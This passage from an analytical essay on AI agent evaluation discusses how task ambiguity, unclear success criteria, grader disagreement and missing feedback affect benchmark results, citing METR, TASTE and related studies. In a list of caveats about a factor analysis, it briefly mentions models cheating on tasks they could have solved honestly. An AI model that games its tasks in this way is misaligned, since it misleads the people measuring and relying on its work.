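The result suggests that the effect isn't confined to software or to hidden tests with a single accepted answer. But GDPval is a one-shot test in which the model can't ask questions. A model that overlooks a gap in the instructions may hand in the same spreadsheet as one that notices the gap but can only guess. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a third condition in which the model can ask questions, or a grader who gives credit for stating an assumption.

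### Which missing details matter?

Because evaluators know exactly what is missing from a task they have edited, they can compare one kind of detail with another. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labelled the information in every SWE-bench Verified issue by type, such as the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the bug. They then removed selected types, usually one at a time, from 65 bug reports that contained every type.

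Removing the expected behaviour or the reproduction steps did not significantly reduce the agents' success, although earlier research found that human developers value both. Removing suggested fixes did reduce it, and removing both the fixes and clues to the fault's location reduced it most. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses similar measurements to train models to ask about the details that most affect success.

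This is useful to someone writing bug reports, but it can mislead someone rating ambiguity, because a drop in success after a deletion doesn't prove that the task became more ambiguous. A suggested fix is part of the answer, so deleting it makes the bug harder to repair but leaves what counts as a repair just as clear. The expected behaviour is much closer to a success criterion, yet removing it had little effect, probably because the agents could infer it from the rest of the report. Greater vagueness doesn't always lower success either. METR found that renaming files and making the instructions less specific helped o1. The evaluator still has to judge whether the missing detail described the goal or how to achieve it.

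### What editing cannot produce

Editing a task isolates the effect of its instructions better than rating natural issues does, because issues with different clarity ratings also differ in subject, length and difficulty. If the agent does worse on the vague version of an edited task over enough attempts, the change in the instructions is the cause, even if raters would disagree about how vague either version is. Some flaws in the original benchmark, such as an unfair test, don't invalidate the comparison because they affect both versions. Memorised answers are a bigger problem, because an agent that recognises the issue can fill in the missing details from memory, which hides the effect of the vagueness. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why some models did well in their Hidden condition.

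However, the vague versions aren't typical of what people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with issues that developers had rated as underspecified, and the developer-rated issues contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts. A bad bug report often includes plenty of detail but omits the one thing that matters, while a summary omits nearly everything, which should make the gap easier to notice.

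Pu and colleagues found that agents can struggle more when a detail is replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it is deleted. Agents tend to make a confident wrong assumption about a vague phrase, whereas an omission might prompt them to ask a question. The published tasks use only deletion. They also exclude conflicting requirements and wording with several valid readings, so this method leaves two of the four kinds of ambiguity largely untested.

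Editing the instructions can hide only what somebody has already written down, so the simulated user always has the answer. A real manager may not have decided yet how fast the search page should be. An agent can therefore do well in all of these experiments by getting facts from a helpful simulated user, without having to help anyone decide what they want.

Evaluators still need natural requests and people to rate them. Tasks edited to remove a detail that is known to matter could help those people rate more accurately. If an evaluator mixed some edited tasks into each batch without identifying them, the raters' scores would show whether they notice the missing detail and whether they wrongly flag the unedited originals.

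## How can unclear success criteria and missing feedback be rated?

A task can stay unclear even after an agent has asked every sensible question, because the people judging the work may not be able to say what they want. If the shop's manager can't explain what "fast" means, rewording the request won't produce a target. An evaluator needs to know whether a standard exists and who can apply it.

"Unclear success criteria" covers at least three situations:

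- *Hidden criteria.* Someone has written the standard down, but the agent can't see it. The shop might run a script that fails any page slower than two seconds and never mention it in the request.
- *Judgment criteria.* An expert can recognise good work but can't state a rule that someone else could apply. The manager might sort ten versions of the page into acceptable and unacceptable, and sort them the same way a week later, without having any number in mind.
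- *Disputed criteria.* Competent judges apply different standards. The head of sales would accept stock figures that are ten minutes old in return for speed, the warehouse manager wouldn't, and nobody has settled which of them is right.

An evaluator can solve the problem of hidden criteria by showing them to the agent. Criteria that depend on judgment require an expert grader, and the agent can learn them only from examples or by asking. When criteria are disputed, disclosing them doesn't help until someone decides whose standard counts. If nobody has chosen a standard yet, someone has to choose one first, because people will probably make different guesses about what it is.

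A rater can usually distinguish these situations by asking two questions. Could a stranger apply the standard from a written description? If not, would two people who know the client's needs reach the same verdict on the same work? An evaluator can answer the second question by experiment.

### Working code that fails review

A single task can have several kinds of criteria, as METR found when it compared automatic scoring with full human review. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. METR scored the agent with the maintainers' own tests, which the agent couldn't see. Its average success rate was 38%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way.

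METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions, each to a different issue, and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept without substantial extra work. The table gives the share of solutions with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
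| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Code is wordy, fragile or hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main function, the four solutions that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed, though four is a tiny sample. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers spent on an average issue. METR's staff, not the maintainers, made this rough estimate.

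Unclear instructions don't seem to explain these problems. METR read all the issues and considered them clear, and the projects discuss their work in public. An agent could have learned a good deal about documentation and formatting from the existing code, so a rater shouldn't count those standards as hidden. Whether code is hard to maintain is closer to a judgment criterion, so it makes sense to rate each important criterion separately instead of giving the whole task one label. The projects also matter, because both are large and strict, and a small project with looser standards might have accepted some of the same work.

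Hidden tests can also be too strict, as the flawed tasks in SWE-bench showed. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write these tests to check one specific change, not to define what every valid solution must do.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each contribution, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the models' acceptance rates and their scores on the automatic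 tests from about 35 percentage points to about 24.

The 68% figure is relevant to rating success criteria because about a third of the human work had met a project's standard once and failed when a maintainer applied it again. Maintainers may disagree about the standard, but the reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and some may have made careless mistakes. METR assigned each contribution to a single maintainer, so its data can't separate these causes.

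The maintainers also estimated how close each contribution was to being acceptable. The human contributions averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more, so the maintainers mostly thought the human work was nearly ready, even when they sent it back. Criteria can look more disputed when graders can only accept or reject work than when they can also rate how close it came, so an evaluator should collect both judgments.

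### When the only standard is an expert's opinion

Some research tasks have no test for a reviewer to compare results with. Kinniment and colleagues included two such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, according to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Two accounts of the other task, designing new AI evaluations, seem to conflict. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet they placed the newest models borderline above their bar. Both could be true, because a design can be just about acceptable without being one that a busy researcher would use. The difference matters for measuring how fast models are improving, because a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one, while a graded scale shows earlier progress.

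Neither account reports how far the graders agreed. Five graders who all write "borderline" could produce the same average as five who split between "useful" and "useless". The first group shares a standard, and the designs fall close to it. The second group disagrees about what a good evaluation is, so a later model could raise its average by pleasing only one side.

Political scientists have run a similar test. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published but mostly fail to pick better questions. Criteria may explain part of this difference, because researchers probably share more standards for judging whether a study can answer its question than for judging whether the question was worth asking. But models may instead be worse at choosing questions, and the paper also mentions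 broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments already exceeds a human expert baseline. To find out how much the criteria matter, an evaluator would need to compare how often experts agree about the questions with how often they agree about the designs.

### Expert disagreement as a measure

The psychologists James Voss and Timothy Post defined an ill-structured problem as one whose solutions experts disagree about. For example, specialists on the Soviet economy who had studied its harvests for years might still have given the government opposite advice on how to increase them. To apply this definition, an evaluator can ask several experts to score the same work and count how often they disagree.

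If $n$ experts grade one piece of work and $a$ of them accept it, the share of pairs of experts who reach opposite verdicts is

$$D = \frac{2a(n-a)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five graders, $D$ is 0 if they are unanimous, 0.4 if they split four to one, and 0.6 if they split three to two. Because these are the only possible values, an evaluator has to average $D$ over several pieces of work to get a useful rating for a task.

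The choice of submissions affects how much graders agree. Every grader would reject a blank search page, however strongly they disagree about speed and accuracy. If the submissions are all terrible or all superb, the graders' agreement won't show how they would judge a close case. The evaluator should therefore include submissions from several agents and people, preferably near the level at which graders start to accept them. The ratings of two tasks can then be compared even if current agents do very badly at one of them.

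When graders give numbers instead of verdicts, the evaluator should separate harshness from real differences in standards. Suppose one grader gives three versions of the search page 2, 3 and 4 points, and a second gives them 3, 4 and 5. They disagree about every score but rank the pages identically. If the second grader had given 5, 4 and 3, the two would disagree about which page is best. The correlation is perfect in the first case because it measures only how consistently the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The graders might still reject different pages, so an evaluator who needs a pass mark should also report how often they agree on which pages pass.

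How much graders agree can depend heavily on who they are. On METR's internal pull requests, contractors' scores correlated at 50 to 60%, and maintainers' scores at 88 to 91%, probably because maintainers know what the code is for and which habits the team follows, while contractors have to guess. An evaluator who had only the contractors' scores might conclude that the criteria were disputed, even though the maintainers mostly shared an unwritten standard. So the first step is to decide whose agreement counts. For METR's code, it is probably the maintainers', because they have to keep working with the changed code.

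### How TASTE raised agreement to 77%

The most detailed recent evidence on expert disagreement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them.

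For each question, four researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

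| Judgments included | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 19 | 83% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Two people who talk may settle on a view that another pair, after its own discussion, doesn't share. Measuring agreement only within a group that conferred would miss this, so evaluators should always compare the group's ratings with those of someone who didn't take part.

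The researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only after discussion, and only when they reported strong confidence. Those judgments make up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, or about 18%. Most of the rest are excluded because their two scores differ by less than 2 points.

Because so few comparisons would make a very small benchmark, Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Requiring the 2-point gap raised agreement on these pairs too, from 64% to 79%. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

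Baig and colleagues made that estimate by drawing one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checking whether the higher score went to the same proposal. They combined scores from different people because often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals. They could do this for 85 proposal pairs. When they used only people who had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement, but on just 50 of the 92 pairs. Experts therefore seem to agree with the benchmark's answers about four times in five.

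The filters remove many of the most ill-structured cases. A researcher who can't decide whether an important but risky project beats a modest and safe one is likely to report weak or medium confidence or give the two similar scores, and either response excludes the pair. The 77% therefore applies only to the clearer comparisons, in a subject where the same people started out barely above chance. The 53% and 49% include the hard cases, so they are a better guide to how ill-structured the task of judging research proposals is.

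Baig and colleagues' filters use the confidence and scores of the one researcher whose preference supplies the answer, and the other two researchers' scores then serve as a check. The filters therefore don't simply remove every pair that the researchers disagreed about, and they don't guarantee the 77% figure. It may still be slightly optimistic, because Baig and colleagues judged the filters partly by how much they raised agreement in the same data. The filters also remove some pairs that aren't ill-structured. Two proposals can get similar scores because they are equally good by a standard that everyone shares, just as two delivery routes can differ by only a few metres.

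This filtering is sensible for a benchmark that needs an answer key, because there's little point in marking a model wrong for picking the proposal that half the experts prefer. On the 92 remaining pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60% when it used the most reasoning, and nearly every other model was within the range that guessing could produce. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning.

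Part of the gap between 60% and 77% comes from the model judging how well each proposal answered its question, which the researchers' instructions told them not to focus on. Baig and colleagues gave models the same instructions, but the models still gave this criterion a lot of weight when two proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. So a model can do badly on a task with judgment criteria partly because it ignores a stated criterion, and a rating of the task won't reveal that.

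An evaluator could also keep the disputed pairs and change the scoring. The models in TASTE give a probability that each proposal will win, which Baig and colleagues convert into a choice. If three of four experts prefer proposal A, a model that gives A a probability of 75% matches the experts' split, while one that gives it 99% understates their disagreement. Four experts are too few to estimate such shares precisely, but this approach would use the cases that the filters discard, which are the ones that fit Voss and Post's definition.

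### Careless graders and shared habits

An obvious objection to measuring structure by disagreement is that graders also disagree when they are tired, rushed or not paying attention. TASTE offers some evidence of how often. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

- In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.
- In 6%, both found the text confusing.
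- In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.
- In 5%, it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question.
- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases.
- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, or combined these differently.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Only the disagreements about weight are clearly about success criteria, though those about answering the question may be too. Together, these two kinds make up about a quarter of all the disagreements. The first three causes account for about a third, and more careful reading, clearer writing or a better search of earlier work would remove many of those disagreements.

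Two researchers may want the same thing from a project but disagree about whether it will work. This is a disagreement about facts, and running the project could settle it, though that might take months. A rater should record this as slow feedback, not as a disputed standard.

Limited time probably made these problems worse. The researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, a day of study for each proposal would remove some of the disagreement, though it might also create more, because people who look closely can find new reasons to differ.

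An easy way to measure carelessness is to have graders score some of the work twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their first answers. Suppose all graders share one standard but accidentally give the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Two graders will then disagree when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of cases. A single grader who scores the same work twice will also contradict themselves 18% of the time. If different graders disagree in 40% of cases, the other 22 percentage points must come from lasting differences between the graders. These could be differences in knowledge rather than standards, so the evaluator should also ask graders for their reasons.

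Experts can also agree out of shared habit, which makes a problem look better structured than it is. Doctors agreed for centuries that bleeding patients helped to cure fevers. Measuring their disagreement would have given a low score, but almost no information about whether the treatment worked. Graders from the same company or school may also share habits. The ten researchers in TASTE came from two organisations, and Baig and colleagues warn that the researchers' views may not represent those of the wider field.

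A defender of Voss and Post could reply that structure was never supposed to guarantee truth. If everyone who judges the work applies the same standard, the solver has a definite target, even if it's a bad one. For example, an agent that prescribed bleeding would have passed a medical exam in 1700. The reply seems right for an evaluator who wants to know how clearly a task defines success. But low disagreement shows only that the judges share a standard. To find out whether the standard is good, an evaluator has to compare the verdicts with later results, such as whether patients recovered or whether the accepted code caused fewer faults.

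It also helps to recruit graders who trained in different places. If maintainers from one project all accept a piece of work and maintainers from another reject it, the criteria are local habits. A rater should then write them into the task's instructions, because a competent outsider can't be expected to know them. If both groups agree, the agent can reasonably rely on general professional knowledge.

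### Feedback during the work

Feedback needs its own rating, because even an exact score can't help an agent if it arrives after the agent has stopped working. In TASTE, the models state a preference and get no feedback during the task on how well they are doing.

Feedback can be good in some respects and useless in others, so it helps to grade four properties. A simple scale might look like this:

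| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Has little connection with the final score | Usually rises and falls with the final score | Is the same check that will decide the score |
| Cost | The agent can't afford it | The agent can afford it a few times | The agent can use it as often as it likes |
| Delay | Arrives after the work is due | Arrives in time, but only after a long wait | Arrives within seconds or a few minutes |
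| Diagnostic detail | Gives one overall result | Shows which part is wrong | Shows which part is wrong and why |

In the apostrophe job, the twelve tests score 2 for exactness, cost and delay. They score 1 for detail, because they show the agent which searches fail but not why. For the slow search page, the manager's opinion is exact if the manager will also decide whether to accept the work. It may explain what is wrong, but the agent can ask only a few times and might wait hours for a reply. The number of complaints is easy to count, but it takes weeks to change, so it is no use for a job due on Friday. A score of 0 for delay makes feedback useless whatever its other scores, which is a good reason to keep the four grades separate.

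Cost and delay together limit how many times an agent can check its work. If it has $T$ hours and a budget of $B$ dollars, and each check takes $d$ hours and costs $c$ dollars, an agent that waits for each result can make at most

$$\min\left(\frac{T}{d}, \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

checks. Suppose the shop offers a load test that simulates a thousand customers. It takes 40 minutes and costs $25, and the agent has eight hours and $200. There is time for twelve tests but money for only eight. Raters who find words like "expensive" too vague could use this number, because it has the same meaning for a website and a chemistry laboratory.

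Some inexact feedback becomes more exact if the agent takes the time to repeat the measurement. Suppose the search page's load time varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. After loading the old and new versions once each, the agent can't tell whether it has saved 0.2 seconds. If it loads each version 32 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1 seconds, which is small enough to make a saving of 0.2 seconds fairly convincing.

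Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the agent measures the wrong thing. If customers are complaining about how long they wait for the last product to appear, a timer that stops at the first one measures the wrong wait, even if it is accurate to the millisecond. Raters should therefore grade exactness by how closely the feedback matches the final verdict, not by how many decimal places it has. The unit tests in METR's *Research Update* would have given exact feedback on the code's main function but almost no useful feedback on its documentation.

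Raters also have to decide whether to count feedback that the agent can create. A good engineer who is given no tests will write some. If the instructions define the right result clearly, the agent's own tests can be nearly as useful as the official ones. If they don't, the agent will build its misunderstanding into its tests and pass them all. When rating the supplied materials, raters should therefore record what feedback comes with the task and note whether the agent has enough information to create more.

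METR's study of mergeable code combines unclear criteria with missing feedback. The agents had one attempt at each issue and no comments from reviewers, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer replies. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The 24-point gap could reflect standards the agents didn't know or the lack of a second attempt, and the results can't separate the two effects.

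An evaluator could separate the effects of hidden criteria and missing feedback by running agents on the same issues under three conditions. One group would start with a written list of the maintainers' standards. A second would start with only the issue and revise after one round of comments. A third would also start with only the issue but revise without comments, to show how much a second attempt helps on its own. If the list closed most of the gap, hidden criteria were the main problem. If the comments helped much more than the list, the maintainers were probably applying standards they could recognise in code but hadn't managed to write down.

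## Do messier ratings predict that agents do worse?

METR's messiness scores predicted how well agents performed, at least on the tasks and models it studied in 2025. Kwa and colleagues compared each task's score with the difference between agents' actual success rate and the rate predicted from the task's length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. If length alone predicts a 60% success rate, one more point of messiness would lower the prediction to about 52%.

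They call this departure the excess success rate, but they define it in two ways. For the messiness regression, they subtract:

$$E = S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}}$$

Comparisons between models also divide the result by $S_{\text{predicted}}$. If agents succeed 40% of the time on a task where length predicts 50%, the excess is −10 percentage points by subtraction and −20% by division. The paper's text gives the effect as "roughly 8.1%", but the regression uses subtraction, so the figure means percentage points. The difference matters most for hard tasks. When the predicted rate is 10%, losing 8.1 percentage points leaves about 2%, while losing 8.1% of the predicted rate leaves about 9%.

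The effect of messiness can be compared with that of task length. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. If success falls that steeply with length, making a task about one and a half times as long would lower success from 50% to 42%. Three points of messiness would lower success about as much as tripling the length.

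In the regression, messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the 97 HCAST tasks in the regression were independent, a rough 95% interval would be 5 to 11 points of success per point of messiness. But many of the tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, and they belong to only 46 families. Treating each family as a single observation widens the interval to between 4 and 12 points.

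### Why the line can't be carried to a score of 12

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Suppose agents succeed on tasks of average messiness exactly as often as length predicts. A task with a score of 12 is 8.8 points messier than average, so the line puts its success rate 8.8 × 8.1 ≈ 71 percentage points below the prediction. If length predicts 50%, the result is an impossible −21%. For a task with a score of 0, the line adds 26 points, which raises a predicted 90% to 116%.

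Kwa and colleagues use a straight line only as a rough guide to the size of the effect. An evaluator could avoid impossible numbers by adding messiness to the curve that METR already fits:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t) - \gamma M\big)$$

Here $M$ is the messiness score minus the average score, and $\gamma$ is the penalty for each point. If the first extra point lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 42%, then 8.8 extra points lower it to about 5%. That is at least a possible rate, but it is still a guess, because METR has no task with a score of 9 or more to check it against.

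The narrow range of messiness scores can also lower the R², just as height is a poor guide to who scores most in a professional basketball league because nearly all the players are tall. Across tasks scoring from 0 to 16, messiness might explain much more than a quarter of the variation, or the penalty might level off once a task is messy enough.

### What else do messy tasks have in common?

Messier tasks tend to be longer, and subtracting the success rate predicted from length corrects for this only if the prediction is accurate. It may be too high for long tasks. METR measured length from successful human attempts, and people failed more than half the time on many of the longer tasks. Those who succeeded were probably faster than average, so METR may have recorded some twelve-hour tasks as eight-hour ones. Agents would then fall short of the prediction on long tasks whether or not these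 were messy, and the shortfall would appear in the regression as an effect of messiness.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. If a vague request makes people slower, the extra time raises the task's measured length and lowers the predicted success rate, so some of the harm done by messiness is attributed to length. It isn't clear which bias is larger. Fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, as in the formula above, wouldn't reduce either bias, because both come from the human times.

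Differences in subject matter can mislead in the same way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks, 70 open-ended and 30 with an explicit target to beat. The open-ended tasks come from seven fields, while the others cluster in fields where a program can compute a target. The paper doesn't compare the two groups' success rates, because a lower rate on the open-ended tasks could be due to the subject matter rather than the lack of a target.

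### Twenty-five factors and almost no signal

Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to over- and underperform on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 between different models' excess success rates. This suggests that some shared property of the tasks besides length affects how hard they are for agents.

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's tasks and results looked for what, besides length, makes tasks hard for agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the same tools an agent would have, then rated it on about 25 factors. Nearly all of these were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can check its exact score without limit and using few resources, whether it can recover from any mistake, and whether it can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows. The researcher compared the answers with how far two Anthropic models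 (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) fell short of the success rate that task length predicted.

The study found almost no evidence that agents do worse on tasks rated as messier. The researcher had named the three most promising factors in advance, and all three had small effects with wide margins of error. One of those effects was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Among the other factors, only the one about known approaches reached significance in the expected direction, and it did so barely, on one of three measures. The threshold for significance was strict because 25 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 72% chance of producing at least one false positive. But few factors would have passed even without that correction.

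The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and offers a long list of reasons why the analysis may have missed it:

- The tasks are too alike, since all are automatically scored and most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.
- GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some factors, and a yes-or-no answer discards detail.
- The human times are imprecise, and a model that cheats scores 0 even on a task it could have solved honestly.
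- Several causes may matter at once and be tangled together.

The similarity of the tasks is probably the best of these explanations, because an effect is harder to detect when few tasks have the factor. Suppose that success rates on a hundred tasks typically differ from the predictions by 30 percentage points. If half the tasks have a factor, an analyst can detect an effect of about 12 points. If only ten have it, the effect has to be about 20 points. The complaint about imprecise human times is also reasonable, though METR found an effect in 2025 with times of the same kind. Measuring the shortfall another way didn't meaningfully change the result, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the explanation.

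This null result is compatible with METR's regression, because METR added 16 factors together, and a sum can predict well even when each factor alone predicts poorly. If 16 independent factors each had a correlation of 0.125 with excess success, their sum would have a correlation of 0.5 (an R² of 0.25). With a hundred tasks, a single correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so testing the factors one at a time would probably miss most of them.

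METR's result may partly reflect the models available at the time. Developers have since trained models that may handle the factors METR chose better. Someone could easily check this by comparing METR's original ratings with the newer models' results.

The 2026 analysis also tests only part of what makes a task ill-structured. Several of its factors concern feedback, but none covers whether the goal is clear or whether competent judges would agree about the result.

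### Changing one feature of the same task

Comparing different tasks will always leave room for such doubts, so it is worth looking at experiments that change a single task. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does this with feedback. In twelve of its tasks, an agent performs an operation that changes something, and the reply leaves it unclear whether the operation worked. Fifteen models attempted each task under both possibilities, which makes 180 attempts for each:

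| Condition | Completed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version of the task | 70 |
| Unclear reply, and the operation had worked | 67 |
| Unclear reply, and the operation had failed | 14 |

The unclear reply did little harm when the operation had worked, because an agent that carried on anyway was usually fine, but completions fell by four-fifths when the operation had failed. In 235 of the 310 attempts where the agent received an unclear reply, it neither managed to check the system's state nor successfully retried the operation. Missing feedback can therefore badly hurt agents' performance, but a rater who had only read the task would have given both unclear versions the same rating.

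METR's file-renaming experiment shows how misleading ratings based on people's experience can be. The messier version took people 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. Given o1's time horizon of 39 minutes at the time and a curve of typical steepness, METR's formula would predict about 60% success on the original and 43% on the messier version. The excess success rate (actual minus predicted) therefore rose from about −26 points to +7 when the task got messier.

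One task is not much evidence, and the rise may be due to chance. METR made about a hundred runs, and if it split them evenly, the 16-point difference has a standard error of nearly 10 points. But the predicted fall of 17 points is much harder to reconcile with the results. Having to open one file after another slowed people down, but it is little trouble for an agent.

Models can also fail tasks that are easy for people. One of METR's own software issues required adding simple comments to ten files of code. Its maintainers did this in less than five minutes, but models failed in all of about 30 runs.

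Results also differ between agents. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require running experiments to find something out. Six of the seven agents succeeded less often on advanced experiments, which leave more decisions to the agent, than on basic ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on the advanced ones (50.0% against 38.9%), but with only 35 tasks, a few lucky runs could explain the exception. Its success rate fell to 30% on the most open tasks, where the agent decides what to try, how often and when to stop. No agent did better on those than on tasks with a fixed quantity to determine.

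### Does structure explain the gap with real work?

Agents that score well on benchmarks often disappoint people who give them real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Showing that messiness causes such results would require testing the agents on a clean version of the same work. ShellBench, for example, gives agents short requests in workspaces cluttered with emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even the leading models fail to complete about four in ten of these tasks, but nobody knows how many they would fail in tidy workspaces.

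OpenAI's study of its own research staff is more useful because it sorts tasks by length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two October figures gives a time horizon of just over two hours. This estimate is crude because it rests on only two numbers, but it is far below the 16 hours or more that the best models had reached on METR's tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 80% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, rather than 46%.

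Messiness could account for all of that if METR's penalty of 8.1 percentage points per messiness point still applies to today's models. It would take four or five extra points, so OpenAI's tasks would have to score about 8 on average. That is the top of the range for METR's tasks but quite ordinary for real work. The slow search page, on the live site, would score at least 7. But nobody has rated OpenAI's tasks, and other explanations could also account for the whole difference.

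OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is a reason for caution about linking messiness to failure. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. A rater would probably not consider the coding work less structured, because a program can measure the code's speed and correctness, whereas looking out for problems takes a good deal of judgment. The coding tasks may just have been longer, more intricate or more dependent on knowing the existing system.

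OpenAI's figures also leave out much of the least structured work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. The success rates describe tasks that someone had already separated from a project and thought worth delegating.

### Missing context, training data and reliability

Missing context is the strongest rival explanation. METR took real issues from one of its own software projects and timed both the maintainers and outside contractors:

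| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Correct a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, and the result still needed changes |
| Half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The three models that METR tested succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR bases its time horizons on people who, like the contractors, are new to the project. A 16-hour horizon for a newcomer corresponds to between about 53 minutes and 3.2 hours for someone who knows the code well. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks, a little over two hours, falls inside that range. If OpenAI estimated human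 effort with its own researchers in mind, familiarity with the code could explain the gap without any effect from messiness.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a handful of issues and models that are now old. The contractors and the models also had different problems. Contractors had to ask what a particular tool was, while the models could identify the tools but had trouble navigating a large codebase.

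Context and structure overlap. An agent that hasn't read the code lacks context it could get by reading more, but if only the manager knows the necessary information, the task itself is incomplete. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that models struggle to infer users' intent and to respect unstated constraints.

However, Cognition's scores don't isolate the effect of that problem. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark to 45.5% on the new one, but the new tasks also have stricter grading and reference solutions that change 67% more files.

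Closeness to training data is harder to test, because well-structured tasks are often the ones that developers train on. When agents did better on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark, than on METR's own tasks, METR suggested that MirrorCode's precise, checkable specifications might be the reason, or that AI companies might already be training on similar tasks, or both. The 2026 factor analysis included a rating for closeness to training data and found no clear effect. But the rating relied on GPT-5.4's guesses about what other models had been trained on, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. A better test would use well-structured tasks in an unfamiliar setting, such as a programming language invented for the purpose. If agents did as well there as on ordinary code, familiarity could not be the main reason for their success.

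The need for reliability can explain why success on benchmarks doesn't translate into useful work, but not why OpenAI's measured success rate was 46% instead of 80%. In a note published by METR, one of its paper's main authors points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. An agent that passes 80% of a benchmark may therefore be useless for a job of the same kind, however tidy the job is.

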